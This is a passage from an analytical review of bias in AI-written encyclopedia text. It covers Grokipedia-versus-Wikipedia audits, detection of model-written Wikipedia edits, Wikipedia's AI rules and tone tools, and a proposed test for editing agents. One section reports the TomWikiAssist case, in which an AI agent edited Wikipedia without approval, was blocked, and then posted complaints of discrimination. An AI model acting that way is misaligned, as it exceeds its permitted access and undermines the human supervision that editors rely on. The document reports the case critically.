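The academic share seems to contradict the earlier audit, which counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only 2 among Wikipedia's. This is probably because Triedman and Mantzarlis counted websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, or with no link at all, so counting websites misses these academic sources. The earlier audit also covered the whole encyclopedia at launch, while the later one covered its most contested and prominent subjects a year later.

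The sorting was less reliable for borderline citations. Two people coding by hand agreed with each other on 90% of the citations where Gemini and a second model had agreed, but on only 30% of those where the models had disagreed. The small difference for opinion pieces could easily be noise. The academic gap is much larger and appeared in all four broad subject areas, so misclassification is unlikely to explain it.

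These figures matter for due weight even though they don't measure slant. Campaign groups choose their subjects to promote a cause. If a model gives each topic space in proportion to the material it has gathered, then the more of that material comes from campaigners, the more of the article their priorities will take up. The table can't show the direction of any resulting slant, because it counts free-market think tanks and environmental charities in the same row.

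Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) began comparing the two encyclopedias in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* The final version appeared in May 2026 and covered 17,790 pairs of articles, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. It found that about a third of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's. The rest cited news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia's on some subjects, such as religion, history, and literature and art.

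By September 2026 Grokipedia had also begun to cite itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 such citations in 29 of the 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. Wikipedia's rules discourage self-citation because it can make a claim appear well supported when the site has merely published it before.

### Praise and conflict in opening sections

Hadad and colleagues examined how articles describe their subjects, which none of those measures covers. They used the opening sections, often the only part people read. From 395 heavily viewed pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, they kept the 374 whose opening sections were long enough. They then used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to judge whether each sentence praises someone or something and whether it focuses on disputes instead of merely mentioning them. A page's two scores are the share of its sentences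 that praise and the share that focus on disputes.

The paper's introduction says that Grokipedia's framing is more "conflict-oriented", but its results show more praise and less conflict in Grokipedia for the US politics pages that differed most between the two encyclopedias. The paper's examples are the pages on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Among the conspiracy pages, those on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones also had more praise in Grokipedia.

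All of these are on the American right. But Triedman and Mantzarlis had the impression that Grok made controversies more prominent, and their two examples are on the left. The article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, dwelt on criticism of his time as chief prosecutor, and the introduction to the one on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, included a row about her remarks on Israel. These observations are consistent if Grokipedia played down controversy on the right and played it up on the left. But both sets of examples are extreme cases, so they can only suggest that pattern.

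Across all the pages, the two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated, from 0.41 for conflict in US politics to 0.65 for both measures in geopolitics. Hadad and colleagues interpret this as broad similarity. Pages with the most praise on Wikipedia did tend to have the most on Grokipedia too, but the correlation doesn't measure whether one encyclopedia gives more praise overall. It would be perfect even if Grokipedia had added the same amount of praise to every Wikipedia page.

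The researchers also extracted statements of who did what to whom, such as one politician crediting another with a peace deal, and marked each as supportive, hostile or neutral. For more than three-quarters of the people and organizations they compared, the balance of support and hostility was nearly the same in both encyclopedias. So at launch, Grok seems to have kept most of Wikipedia's account of events but evaluated a limited number of subjects differently.

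An audit by Philipp Eibl and three coauthors, summarized in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used a trained classifier to place text on a left–right scale. The classifier rated both encyclopedias mostly left of centre, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The audit covered only six pairs of articles, far too few to represent a whole encyclopedia.

### Rating 1,394 politicians

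*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* avoids several of these weaknesses. It covers whole articles about politicians from 145 countries, collected on 26 March 2026, soon after the mass rewrite. The audit had four steps:

1. The researchers listed 9,752 people who had served in a government between 2016 and 2023. They kept the 1,394 who had a usable article in both encyclopedias and whose parties had ideology scores.
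2. They gave each politician the scores of his or her party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and immigration. The scores come from V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties.
3. Four models (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rated every article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy.
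4. A regression estimated how the ratings varied with ideology.

The expert scores are the best feature of the design. If a language model had judged both the politicians' ideology and the articles, its political bias alone could have produced a pattern. The scores are less precise for individual politicians, because a moderate in a radical party gets the party's score.

For each encyclopedia, the regression fits this equation:

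rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + γ

Each *x* is the party's position on one dimension, measured in standard deviations from the sample average. Each β is the change in the rating when the party is one standard deviation higher on that dimension and the same on the other eight. γ is an adjustment for how generous each judge is. These are the dimensions that mattered for at least one encyclopedia, with estimates that are not statistically significant in parentheses:

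| The politician's party | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| is economically right-wing | 0.221 | (−0.005) |
| is committed to democratic pluralism | 0.119 | (0.038) |
| supports LGBT equality | −0.095 | 0.077 |
| avoids populist rhetoric | −0.066 | (−0.025) |
| supports women's equality at work | −0.050 | (0.005) |
| rejects claims of cultural superiority | −0.047 | (−0.024) |
| is open to immigration | (0.026) | 0.036 |

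Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's articles showed no economic slant but were slightly more favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties. That effect was about a third the size of Grokipedia's economic slant.

Even the largest coefficient is modest. If a party moved one standard deviation to the right, its politicians' ratings on Grokipedia would rise by 0.22 on average, equivalent to raising about 22 of every 100 ratings by one step.

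For each politician, the researchers also subtracted the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating. Both articles cover the same person's conduct, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of some politicians having behaved worse than others, which was the objection to Rozado's study of Wikipedia. The economic difference was still 0.226, and the difference for LGBT equality was 0.172. The subtraction can't show which article is closer to the reliable sources, because the judges saw only one article at a time and none of the literature.

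The paper also reports that ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Both figures include considerable differences between judges, so ideology's real share is smaller in each case.

### How much depends on the judge

On average, the four judges gave a non-neutral rating 39% of the time for Grokipedia and 29.7% of the time for Wikipedia. For both encyclopedias, they found bias in the politician's favour more often than bias against. The gap of about 9 points between the encyclopedias is small compared with the gaps between the judges.

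| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

Across both encyclopedias, Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek called 87% neutral. DeepSeek called 84% of Grokipedia's articles neutral, while Claude called 35% of Wikipedia's neutral. If one team had published only the first of these last two figures and another team only the second, a reader comparing them would have concluded that Grokipedia was more neutral, although every judge found Wikipedia more neutral. A percentage of "neutral" articles therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the judge, and only percentages from the same judge are worth comparing.

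All four judges gave exactly the same rating to only 34% of the Wikipedia articles and 14% of the Grokipedia articles. They rarely contradicted one another outright, however, and in 88% of cases their ratings were within one step. Most of the disagreement was about how much praise or criticism an article can contain before it stops being neutral. (The prompt's top grade, "fully neutral", required a neutral tone throughout, and Claude may simply have taken that literally.)

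All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model behind Grokipedia. For Grok, the difference was 62 articles out of 1,394. According to the paper, this suggests that the slant is in the text rather than in the judges. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come from rival models marking down a competitor's work, but weaker evidence against a bias that all four judges share, such as a preference for Wikipedia's style learned in training.

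The researchers also removed the Wikipedia-inspired definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles. The judges gave the same rating without it 86% of the time, so the definition wasn't driving the results. But leaving it out can't remove a preference that a model acquired in training.

Length is another possible confounder, as it was in the comparison of Wikipedia with *Britannica*, and the regression did not control for word count. Comparing only pairs of similar length would be a simple check.

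### American politicians and their voting records

In the most recent audit, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) did run that check, with a different instrument. They compared biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026 and of 1,614 on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections.

A classifier scored every sentence for the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative score minus its average liberal score. In February, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies split almost evenly between leaning further right and further left, with an average shift of 0.001. The November figures for the same people were practically identical, so the pattern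 held before and after the mass rewrite. Across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them of people who are not politicians, the average shift was 0.002.

For 1,022 of the politicians, the researchers compared the biographies with DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress on a left–right scale based on their votes and don't depend on either encyclopedia or any language model. Politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (a slope of 0.437) as on Wikipedia (0.210). The ratio was similar among the third of biography pairs closest in length.

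Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. Their own equation suggests that this is only partly right:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The shift is 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of 0.5, about 0.05 to the left for a liberal with a score of −0.5, and 0.067 to the right for a politician exactly in the middle. Grokipedia exaggerates the positions of both conservatives and liberals, but at these scores the exaggeration is almost four times as large for conservatives.

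It is less certain what the classifier detects. The researchers' example is a sentence about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signing a law against most abortions. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. But a liberal could write that phrase, and it describes a position without endorsing it. An editor might remove "pro-life" as one side's term, or might leave the sentence alone. Grokipedia's steeper slope could therefore mean that it takes politicians' sides, or just that it includes more sentences about what they believe.

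The researchers acknowledge this, and a second test helps only a little. Phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but this was not true for biographies of Democrats. A biography would also contain more of those phrases if it said more about a politician's positions.

The two large audits agree that Grokipedia treats politicians on the right differently from Wikipedia, but they disagree about the left. Koch and Posztos think the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which should favour liberals as well as conservatives. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found that socially liberal politicians got less favourable articles. The samples differ, since only 75 of the 1,394 politicians in that study were American, and an article can sound liberal without being favourable to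 a liberal politician. Having the four judges rate the American biographies would show whether the findings really conflict.

### What could explain the slant

Grok may lean that way in everything it writes, xAI may have instructed it to, or the lean may come from its sources. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations because xAI has not published enough about how Grok finds its sources or how it is told to use them.

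There is a little evidence that the prompts and the sources shaped Grokipedia's text. The articles that xAI copied and those that Grok rewrote differ so sharply that Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect different prompts. Grokipedia's mix of sources also differs from Wikipedia's, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that a model's answers follow one-sided documents even when the prompt asks for balance. Koch and Posztos point out that nobody knows whether a model other than Grok would write the same biographies.

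They did test whether Grokipedia favours the politicians whom Musk supports. The articles on 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172. The articles on 31 Republicans in comparable races where it had spent nothing shifted right by 0.156. The difference is well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a modest bias, but not a large one.

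Outsiders could run an experiment to test whether the slant comes from Grokipedia's sources or from Grok. They could take 50 politicians, collect the sources that each encyclopedia cites for them, and have Grok and two other models write a biography from each set with the same prompt. If the sources caused the slant, all three models' biographies would lean right when based on Grokipedia's sources. If Grok caused it, Grok's biographies would lean right with either set. If neither happened, the most likely cause would be xAI's instructions, which only xAI could test directly.

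It is also unknown whether people would agree with any of these verdicts. Mehdizadeh and colleagues used human coders to sort sources, not to judge neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* says that a comparison with human ratings has yet to be made. A useful panel would include conservatives and liberals who read the articles without knowing which encyclopedia they came from. That would be hard to arrange for articles of 6,500 words, and the raters would need the sources too.

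## Software and agents editing live encyclopedias

Grokipedia publishes articles as its model wrote them. On Wikipedia, people usually add model-written text through their own accounts, one edit at a time, and other editors can change or remove it within minutes. Data from live editing therefore mix how models write, what people ask them to write and how other editors react.

### How much of the text comes from models

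Machine-written articles are older than language models. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of the field, recounts that Wikipedia's first bot turned US census results into articles. Programs have generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. A language model generates new wording each time, so it can praise a town even if no programmer wrote the praise, unlike a program that puts figures into fixed sentences.

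The best-known estimate of language model use in new Wikipedia articles comes from Brooks and colleagues, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate on articles from before GPT-3.5. At that setting, the detectors flagged just over 5% of the new English articles, and smaller shares of the German, French and Italian ones.

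If the false-alarm rate was still 1% in 2024, people had written about 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles, and the rest, about 4% of the sample, contained model-written text. Detectors also miss some model-written text, so Brooks and colleagues present their result as a lower bound. The Signpost (2024) considered the numbers valuable, and possibly reassuring to anyone who had feared that ChatGPT would overrun the site, but had serious concerns about their reliability.

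Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate for articles created in 2026. The best newer figures come from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university teachers assign Wikipedia editing to their students. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, people in Wiki Education's programs had created 3,078 new articles since 2022, and the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178 of them, or just under 6%. Sage Ross, the nonprofit's technology chief, says Pangram flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

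The 6% is an average over several years, including a period when almost nobody used a chatbot. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), which breaks the student program down by term, shows that the flagged share peaked in spring 2025. It then fell to just above 10%, after the organization began scanning students' edits with Pangram and emailing students whose text was flagged. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, so the 10% doesn't measure how much of the students' text in live articles came from a model.

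The emails may have caused the drop, but there was no comparison group, and students who know about the scan have a reason to disguise their text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess how much model-written text Pangram misses, and that tools for making such text look human are improving.

Model-written text is probably more common on the rest of the web than on Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026 had text written or edited by a model, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. The paper's growth rates imply a share of about 9% in August 2024, when the detectors flagged 5% of new Wikipedia articles. The two studies used different methods and counted different things, so the comparison is rough.

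### Promoters and their tools

Brooks and colleagues also examined the flagged articles, which were typically of lower quality than others and often promoted their own authors or favoured one side of a controversy. The data don't establish that the models caused this slant, because some people had used a model to advertise a business or a political cause and would have asked for promotional text. Other flagged articles were on innocuous subjects, where the model had probably only helped with the writing.

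Isolating the model's contribution would require comparing these articles with promotional ones that people wrote unaided before 2022. Without that comparison, the finding is good evidence about who was using models in 2024 but weak evidence of drift.

Models may have made promotion harder to notice. At a panel summarized in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross pointed out that people promoting a person, product or cause used to need effort to write in an encyclopedic tone. A model now does it easily and for many articles at once. Even obscure articles have become targets, because chatbots quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits. If Ross is right, loaded wording will increasingly come from sincere beginners, and publicists' articles will have a suitable tone but a slanted selection of facts.

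Wiki Education worries much less about tone than about citations. Its account of 2025 says that the use of a model wasn't necessarily a problem as long as the content was accurate, since other editors could fix the style. Ross told the panel that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to link a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that in every flagged passage from his students he had found some claim that failed verification. (He was looking for faults in text already under suspicion, and he gave no figure for unflagged passages.)

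The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes a typical case in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. A model had written part of the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* and cited German and French sources. The sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

Such errors also prevent editors from judging neutrality. An editor can delete "remarkable" from a sentence about a beetle without opening a source, but needs one to tell whether the sentence should say that the species "may" be declining. If the cited source is about a different animal, the editor can't use it to check the wording.

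### "Signs of AI writing"

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair model-written text. Editors have also compiled a guide, "Signs of AI writing", which lists the habits they have noticed. These include formatting, such as curly quotation marks and frequent em dashes, and wording, such as overuse of "moreover" and scenery described as "breathtaking".

Inflated significance is the sign most relevant to neutrality. In an example from the guide, a model turns "inventor of the first train-coupling device" into "a revolutionary titan of industry". The guide observes that the subject becomes "simultaneously less specific and more exaggerated", which are two separate faults. An editor can quickly delete praise from a sentence that still contains its facts, but here the praise has replaced the fact. Suppose a model changed "supplies water to about 400,000 people" in the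 invented Veldry Dam article to "plays a vital role in the region". Removing "vital" would leave almost no information, and an editor would have to return to the source for the number.

The guide helps editors find text to check, but it is poor evidence of how models usually write, because editors can record only the cases they notice. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the project, as saying that common catchphrases helped the group spot "some of the most egregious examples".

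Suppose, for example, that models have written 1,000 paragraphs on Wikipedia and 100 of them are puffed. Editors notice 60 of the puffed paragraphs, because they stand out, and 20 of the other 900. Puffed paragraphs then make up three-quarters of the cases editors know about, but only a tenth of all the model-written paragraphs. Once the guide lists puffery as a sign, editors look for it, and the next batch of cases will contain even more puffery.

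People write puffery too. *Product Analytics*, a page on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, cites an October 2024 analysis that found peacock words in 56% of edits in which newer volunteers had added content to the English Wikipedia. Some of those volunteers may have used a chatbot, but most of them probably did not. An editor who treats puffery as proof that a language model wrote the text will therefore accuse many beginners who simply like their subject.

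Controlled experiments support parts of the guide. Reinhart and colleagues, for instance, found that GPT-4o greatly overused certain words and trailing participial clauses. But that study dates from 2024, and the guide's examples also come from whichever models people were using when editors noticed them. According to the guide, its contents are advice rather than policy, and people also use the same phrasing.

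### The rules of 2025 and 2026

English Wikipedia's editors first made bad model-written pages easier to remove. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that allows speedy deletion, without the usual discussion of about a week, when a page has clear signs that a model wrote it. These signs include a leftover "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and references that don't exist. 林 reports that a high score from a detector isn't sufficient grounds. During the debate, one editor who reviews new articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

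In March 2026 the editors went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2 or 44 to 2, depending on the report. The two exceptions are that editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing, provided that it adds no content, and to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

The stated reason for the ban is that model-written text often violates the site's core content policies. These include neutrality, verifiability and the prohibition on original research, so the ban isn't a finding about neutrality in particular. According to Bayer and Bri, other major frustrations in the discussion were cleaning up the text and detecting people who hadn't disclosed that they used a model.

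Another reason, given by Jimmy Wales, is that models still make things up. In an interview reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), he said that newer models do this less often, but that the problem remains "very, very bad". He thinks agents could still be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

According to a headline in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), the ban aims to protect a "purely human-written corpus". A model that wrote perfectly neutral and accurate articles would remove most other objections to AI text, but its articles would still not be human-written. Anyone hoping a good benchmark score will persuade editors to lift the ban should find out how many of them want a purely human-written encyclopedia.

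Editors and developers have also added several automatic measures, none of which checks neutrality:

| Date | Measure on the English Wikipedia | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Edit filter | Possible model-written text |
| 16 September 2026 | Edit filter | Citations that may come from a chatbot |
| 24 September 2026 | Warning when someone pastes text | Hidden data that chatbots attach to copied text |

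The paste warning became the default in all other language editions on 8 October 2026. It will mostly reach people who copy straight from a chatbot, because retyping or cleaning the text removes the hidden data.

The exception for copyediting could let in the shifts in meaning that are hardest to notice, such as when GPT-5 mini changed "will be" to "likely to be" while correcting a student's grammar. An editor who accepted that change would believe they were following the rule, and a reviewer looking for puffery would not catch it. Wiki Education discourages its participants from using either exception.

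Other editions have adopted similar rules, including Ukrainian Wikipedia in May (InternetUA, *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ*, 2026). Its editors may use models to proofread their own text, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

The ban also makes future research harder. Before March 2026, an honest editor had little reason to hide that a model had written a paragraph. Now disclosing this means admitting to a breach, and editors who want their text to stay up will remove the obvious signs. Samples of the model-written text that editors catch after the ban will therefore overrepresent careless users even more than earlier samples did.

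### The TomWikiAssist case

Nearly all of these cases involve a person who asked a model for text and pasted it in. TomWikiAssist, however, was an agent that made its own edits to Wikipedia. Editors blocked it in March 2026 for editing without permission, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). The agent then published posts complaining of discrimination against artificial intelligence.

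The complaint has no bearing on whether the agent wrote neutrally. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002 on condition that they have approval and a human supervisor, whatever they write. An unapproved agent would break this rule even if it only corrected spelling, and an approved bot could follow it and still insert slanted text into thousands of articles.

InternetUA mentions no finding that TomWikiAssist's edits were promotional, hedged or slanted. The block is therefore evidence that the agent broke the rules on bots, but not evidence about its neutrality. To judge its neutrality, someone would have to compare each edit with the sources, preferably without knowing that an agent had made it.

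The case also shows why field data on agents are scarce. Editors stop an unapproved agent as soon as they recognize it, so it leaves few edits to study. Any unrecognized agents may have left many more, but researchers can't tell which edits those are.

### Tone Check

The Wikimedia Foundation's Tone Check uses a small model to check what a newcomer is adding to an article. If the model detects promotional wording, the tool prompts the writer to reconsider, and the writer can revise the text or dismiss the prompt. The model never rewrites anything, so it avoids the needless changes that GPT-4 made when it repaired biased sentences.

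The foundation had a practical reason to try this. In the October 2024 analysis, other editors reverted (undid) 22% of new-content edits that contained peacock words. These edits were 46.7% more likely to be reverted than edits without such words, which implies that about 15% of the latter were reverted. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the reverts, because someone who writes "world-renowned" may also be more likely to leave out a source.

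A randomized test began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Some inexperienced editors saw the prompts, while a control group did not. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* sets out in advance what the foundation would do with each result:

- If people shown a prompt completed at least 20% fewer edits, it would pause the release.
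- If their edits were reverted more often, or more of them ended up blocked, it would also pause.
- If nothing changed, it would pause and look for the reason.
- If more edits were published without biased language and survived, it would go ahead.

Fixing these rules before seeing the data is good practice, because it makes it harder to call any result a success.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives early figures for 8 to 22 September 2025. Prompts appeared in 125 of the 1,377 edits in which the test group published new content, or 9%. That is far below the 56% of edits that contained peacock words in the English analysis. The languages differ, but the main reason for the gap may be that prompts appear only when the model's confidence is fairly high. The team considered lowering the confidence threshold to reach more edits but decided not to change it during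 the test. A lower threshold would raise recall but probably reduce precision.

Writers dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of the published edits where prompts appeared. The figure was 64% on desktop computers and 39% on mobile devices. These figures don't measure how often the prompts were wrong, because an edit counts even if the writer followed two prompts and dismissed only the third, and because newcomers are not reliable judges of encyclopedic tone.

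The prompts don't seem to have made many people abandon their edits. Writers completed 66.7% of edits that triggered a prompt, compared with 68.3% of edits in the control group that would have triggered one. This is a relative drop of 2.3%, well below the 20% drop that would have stopped the release.

Edits with a prompt were reverted less often than similar edits in the control group, by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile, but the evidence is weak. These also appear to be relative changes. Only about 100 of the 125 edits came from desktops, and if around 15% of such edits are normally reverted, a relative drop of 5.3% is less than one edit. The mobile figure comes from a few dozen edits at most. The foundation said it needed more data.

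When writers revised their text after seeing a prompt, their edits were reverted at close to half the control group's rate. But this comparison loses the benefit of randomization, because people who take advice are probably more careful writers anyway, and the control group includes both people who would have taken it and people who would have ignored it. The differences were small in the fair comparison, which is between everyone who saw a prompt and everyone in the control group who would have seen one.

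The foundation later completed a final analysis of the full test, which supersedes these early numbers. It planned to turn Tone Check on by default for inexperienced editors on the three Wikipedias in the week of 23 March 2026, but to pause if the prompts had no effect. The task tracker now lists that release as completed, so the foundation must have judged the final result favourable, though that doesn't show how large the effect was. The release to all other Wikipedias is still listed as open.

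A lower revert rate would also be only indirect evidence of neutrality. Editors revert edits for many reasons, and they may leave a slanted paragraph alone for months if its tone is suitable. The test's other main measure was the share of new-content edits published without biased language. If the foundation used the same model to count those, replacing "iconic" with praise the model doesn't recognize would count as an improvement. Experienced editors could avoid this problem by rating a sample of edits without knowing which group each came from.

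Tone Check is designed to catch puffery and does not assess weight. It is more useful for beginners who don't know that "beloved" is a problem than against the publicists Ross described, who can have a chatbot remove the loaded words before they start editing.

### Revise Tone

The same model also searches published articles. In a task called Revise Tone, newcomers see a passage that the model flags as promotional, with guidance on how to rewrite it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve Tone* reports on a small user test of an early version, in which participants explored an article about dolphins that included the word "great". Only one identified the word as non-neutral, while others wanted to check facts or add pictures. After a short tutorial, three said they felt more confident about spotting tone problems.

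The foundation then compared Revise Tone with its existing tasks, but had to correct the experiment's design partway through. At first, newcomers in the test group saw Revise Tone before any other task, so they came across fewer Add a Link tasks, which are the easiest, and looked less successful as a result. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update and Restart Revise Tone Experiment* describes the fix. Both groups could now do Add a Link tasks in the usual order. The test group could also do Revise Tone, and the control group could do Copyedit, a general request to improve an article's language.

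The new version started at the end of March 2026 on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revise Tone Structured Task*, newcomers completed tasks at a 38.7% higher rate than with Copyedit, and the quality of their edits did not drop. The test ended on 9 July, and the task is now available to everyone on those four sites.

This is decent evidence that newcomers find a marked passage easier to work on than a vague request to copyedit. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team published the results as soon as they reached statistical significance. Researchers who check a running experiment repeatedly and report at the first significant result tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

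The result also doesn't show that the articles became more neutral. The project counts an edit as constructive if nobody reverts it within 48 hours. A newcomer's change from "a celebrated painter" to "a well-known painter" would probably count as constructive, although it hardly improves the sentence. So would an unnecessary rewording, since few editors bother to undo harmless ones.

Needless changes may be common because promotional sentences are rare in Wikipedia as a whole, which was also the problem with Bertsch and Bethard's puffery classifier. Revise Tone can reduce the risk by showing people only the passages the model flags with the highest confidence. To find out whether that is enough, the foundation could ask experienced editors to rate a few hundred passages before and after the newcomers' changes.

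### Grokipedia's edit review

On Grokipedia, the roles are reversed. Readers suggest changes to articles, and Grok accepts or rejects them.

Grok has all the authority in this process, which resembles Wikipedia's only on the surface. A Wikipedia editor who thinks a revert was unfair can appeal to other editors, some of whom may disagree with the editor who made it. Grok reviews complaints about articles that Grok wrote, so the same bias may affect both the writing and the review. As a judge in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Grok-4 rated far more of these articles neutral than Claude Opus 4.6 did, so Grok could reject many complaints that Claude would uphold. The opposite risk is that Grok accepts complaints from whoever argues most persistently, which would reward campaigners.

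A researcher could test which of these happens more often by submitting matched pairs of suggestions, such as removing the same unsourced praise from articles on a left-wing and a right-wing politician, and comparing how often Grok accepts each. Each suggestion would have to be a correction that the sources clearly support, so that the experiment didn't damage the articles.

DiResta and Robertson reported in *Lawfare* that Grok stopped reviewing suggestions in April 2026 and that the site did not announce this. No article changed from late April until early August, so a slanted sentence that a reader reported in May would still have been there in July, even if the evidence against it was strong.

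## How to test an agent that edits an encyclopedia

Testing an agent on a private copy of an encyclopedia can show what the agent does to a text by itself, which data from live editing can't, and it keeps the agent's mistakes away from readers. The test below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it, although many of its parts come from published studies. Its pass marks are judgments that an encyclopedia's editors might set differently.

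### Four tasks

Before each task, the testers assemble a packet of sources for both the agent and the people who rate its work, so nobody has to argue about which sources are reliable. Some packets should cover real but obscure subjects, and others invented ones, like the Veldry Dam, which a model can't have read about in training.

1. **Write an article.** The agent gets about 20 documents. The testers have already recorded which views the documents support and in what proportions.
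2. **Repair a flagged sentence.** The agent gets the sentence, the surrounding paragraph and the passage that the sentence cites. Without the passage, it can't tell whether a "possibly" belongs there.
3. **Leave a neutral sentence alone.** The instruction is the same as for repairs ("correct this sentence if it breaches the policy"), and the testers mix the two kinds of sentence. The neutral ones should include traps, such as an insult properly attributed to the person who made it, or "dictator" where the sources use the word.
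4. **Work from bad sources.** The packet contains only press releases, or only one side of a dispute. A good agent reports the facts plainly, attributes the claims and warns the editor that independent sources are missing.

The bad-source task needs a control, so the testers also write a plain version of each promotional packet with the same facts. Any puffery in an article based on the plain packet comes from the model, and any extra puffery in the article based on the promotional packet comes from the sources. A comparison like this would have shown how much of STORM's promotional tone came from the web.

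Experienced editors should do a share of the same tasks, because an agent's error rate means little without a human one beside it.

### Three scores

**Puffery** is the number of phrases per 1,000 words that praise the subject without giving information. People who have the sources at hand mark these phrases, because a word list would miss ones like "cementing its place in the region's history".

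The **certainty** test compares how certain each claim sounds in the article and in its source. One group of raters sees only the article's claims and another sees only the source passages. Both rate certainty from 1 (speculation) to 5 (plain fact). If a source says the dam "may have" lowered the water table (2) and the article says it did (5), the claim scores +3. A negative score means the agent added doubt.

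Testers measure **slant** with matched subjects that differ only in affiliation. They write a packet about an invented politician who passed a popular law and once overclaimed expenses, then copy it and change only the party. Because the two politicians have behaved identically, the test avoids the main objection to Rozado's study of Wikipedia. Raters score each article from −2 to +2, as the judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* did, and the slant is the average difference in score between the two versions. They also compare how much space each article gives to the law and to the expenses.

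The label swap also works for rival companies or churches, but some facts are more notable under one label than the other. A vote against gun control is routine for a Republican but unusual for a Democrat, so a fair article might give it more space in the Democrat's version. The packets should include only facts that would be equally ordinary for both.

A single combined score would throw most of this away. Suppose three agents each write 100 sentences, and each faulty sentence has one fault:

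| Sentences out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffed | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| One step less certain than the source | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| One step more certain than the source | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| No fault | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average certainty score | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |

Agents A, B and C are all "80% neutral". An editor could repair most of Agent A's faults by deleting words, but would have to open the sources to find Agent B's. Agent C misstates the certainty of 18 claims, yet its average certainty score is zero because its overstatements and understatements cancel out. Testers should report the two kinds of error separately. They should also report slant separately for each topic, because an agent that favours the left on immigration and the right on taxes could also average zero.

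### False alarms when bias is rare

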